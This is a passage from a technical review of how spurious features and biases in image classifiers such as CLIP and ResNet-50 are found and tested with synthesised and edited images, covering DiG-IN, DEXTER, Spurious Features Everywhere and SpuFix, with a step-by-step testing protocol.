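where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that two classifiers assign to class $y$. The search therefore favours images that only one classifier assigns to the class, rather than typical examples.

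With CLIP as $f$ and an ordinary ImageNet classifier as $g$, the search produced waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge", and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". CLIP chooses a class by comparing an image with the class name, so a picture that matches part of the name can score highly. Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for real pictures of the same things, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them.

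A careful look at ordinary test results would have exposed the bridge bias, because CLIP labels 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". The spoons are a better argument for synthesis, because the photographs collected for the class "wooden spoon" are unlikely to include a metal spoon on a wooden table.

DiG-IN's edits of real photographs can show what a suspect unit responds to. For a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising its activation added sand and lowering it removed sand, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. In another test, changing the surface of the water made a classifier label photographs of a fireboat and an alligator "great white shark", although no part of a shark appeared in them.

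DEXTER instead searches for words to use in an image generator's prompt. Carnemolla and colleagues tested it on 30 ImageNet classes, 15 of them with known spurious features, and counted how many of 100 generated images per class the network recognised as that class. In the 15 classes with spurious features, the network recognised 63% of the images from DEXTER's prompts, compared with 43% from prompts that just named the class. In the other 15 classes, the figures were 88% and 86%. These results are consistent with DEXTER finding cues that the class name leaves out, but they varied so much between classes that the size of the gain is uncertain.

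DEXTER was also tested on two datasets with known biases. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the people labelled blonde are men. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. An ordinary classifier does much worse on the exceptions. DEXTER found words for each class, and CLIP matched them to photographs in the dataset to form groups. A new classifier was then trained with extra weight on whichever group it did worst on. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

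| How the groups were formed | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Human labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Captions of misclassified photographs (B2T) | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Descriptions of low-confidence photographs (LADDER) | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |

DEXTER does about as well as methods that look for the bias in photographs. Its advantage is that it can find the words without a dataset, though forming the groups and retraining the classifier still require one.

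For a third test, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers on the FairFace dataset to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One classifier's training data had equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The other's had mostly men in the younger group and mostly women in the older one. DEXTER made 50 images for each class, and a language model captioned them and wrote a report on possible biases.

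Raters gave DEXTER's reports an average of 4.0 out of 5, and the reports' average similarity to ones based on real training photographs was 0.90. Neither figure is strong evidence that DEXTER detects bias. The raters already knew which biases the data contained, and two reports on young faces by the same language model may be similar whatever the classifier has learned. It would be more convincing if raters who didn't know the answer could identify the biased classifier from the reports.

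### Spurious cues in photographs

Researchers have also found spurious cues in photographs across a thousand classes, usually with some help from synthetic images. Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet labels the five most important units for each class as "core" or "spurious". According to Augustin and colleagues, people chose the labels by looking at heatmaps on photographs and at images altered to activate the unit. All five units for "dog sled" were labelled spurious, and none responded to a sled.

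Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They multiplied each activation in the second-to-last layer of a robust ResNet-50 by its weight in the class score. Principal component analysis then found the directions in which these products varied most across the training photographs of the class. This splits the class score into separate contributions:

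$$f_k(x) = c_k + \alpha_1(x) + \alpha_2(x) + \dots$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score of image $x$ for class $k$, $c_k$ is a constant and each $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of one component. One component for "hummingbird" responded to red bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the class's training photographs.

For each class, a researcher looked at ten components, each represented by its five top-activating training photographs, heatmaps and an image optimised from plain grey. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the photographs would in principle have been enough to identify the features. The optimised images were mainly useful for judging how harmful each feature was. For example, an image that shows a feeder without a bird and still gets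 the label "hummingbird" suggests that the feeder alone is enough to produce that label.

They then checked this on real photographs by using the components to search the web for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds "hummingbird". Some of those pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. So a dataset search can separate a cue from its object if it covers a larger collection and the researcher excludes pictures of the object.

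Splitting the score also allows a repair, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix, that removes a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive. In an invented example, the constant is 2, a bird adds 6, a feeder adds 5, and the best competing class scores 6. An image of a feeder alone scores 7, so the classifier labels it "hummingbird". After the repair it scores 2 and loses the label, while an image of a bird at a feeder drops from 13 to 8 and keeps it. The repair had a negligible effect on ordinary test accuracy.

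The method finds differences among photographs of the same class, so it works best when only some of them contain the cue. If every training photograph of a dumbbell had shown the same arm, the arm's contribution would have been constant and no component would have isolated it. Synthesis could still have produced an image of the arm, as it did in 2015.

### Testing a suspected cue

A generated image can make a classifier look biased when the bias is in the generator. For example, suppose a classifier estimates age and ignores gender. The prompt "executive" might activate its "fifties" class because the generator gives executives grey hair. If the generator also makes 90% of its executives men, someone looking at the images will probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier associates men with age.

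Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether a misleading starting prompt, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", would affect DEXTER's results, and it still found features of the right class. They also added the main cue from each written report to the prompt, which raised the classifier's activation. Both checks are useful, but the same generator drew all the images, so neither removes the effect of the generator's own biases. For the executives, it would help to count the men in the generator's images of executives that don't activate the class. If 88% of those are men, the 90% is little evidence that the classifier is biased.

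The suspected bias then needs a test on photographs:

1. **Synthesise.** Make several images for the class or unit, preferably with more than one method, and look for anything that keeps appearing but doesn't belong.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** Write it as a prediction that could fail, such as "adding an arm makes the label 'dumbbell' more likely".
3. **Edit photographs.** Use photographs that played no part in the first two steps. Add the cue to some that lack the object, and remove it from some that show both. Make control edits of a similar size, such as adding a leg instead of an arm.
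4. **Measure the change in output.** Compare the network's labels and probabilities before and after each edit, and compare the effect with that of the control edits.

The results for the dumbbell might look like this, with invented figures for the share of photographs labelled "dumbbell".

| | With an arm | Without an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 90% | 60% |
| No dumbbell | 25% | 1% |

In that case, removing the arm would eliminate a third of the network's correct answers, and an arm alone would produce the wrong label in a quarter of photographs. With 200 photographs in each cell, the standard error of each figure is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so chance could not explain differences this large. If adding a leg raised the rate of wrong labels only from 1% to 2%, the effect would be specific to arms.

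The editing method should not use the network's gradient. DiG-IN's does, so its edits could contain a faint adversarial pattern along with the sand, and that pattern might account for some of the change in confidence. Pasting in the cue avoids this, as when pasted noodles changed the classification from frying pan to wok, but a pasted object can look out of place. Unedited photographs, when suitable ones exist, avoid both problems. For a familiar attribute such as gender, the easiest test is to compare the classifier's error rates on labelled photographs of men and women. Synthesis is more useful for cues that nobody thought to label.

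When testing for a suspected trojan, the choice of photographs matters as much as the edit. The green star works only on wallets, which are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a researcher pasted the star into 200 photographs from randomly chosen classes, there would be only an 18% chance that any of them showed a wallet. If a trigger seems to do nothing, researchers therefore need to test it on each class separately.
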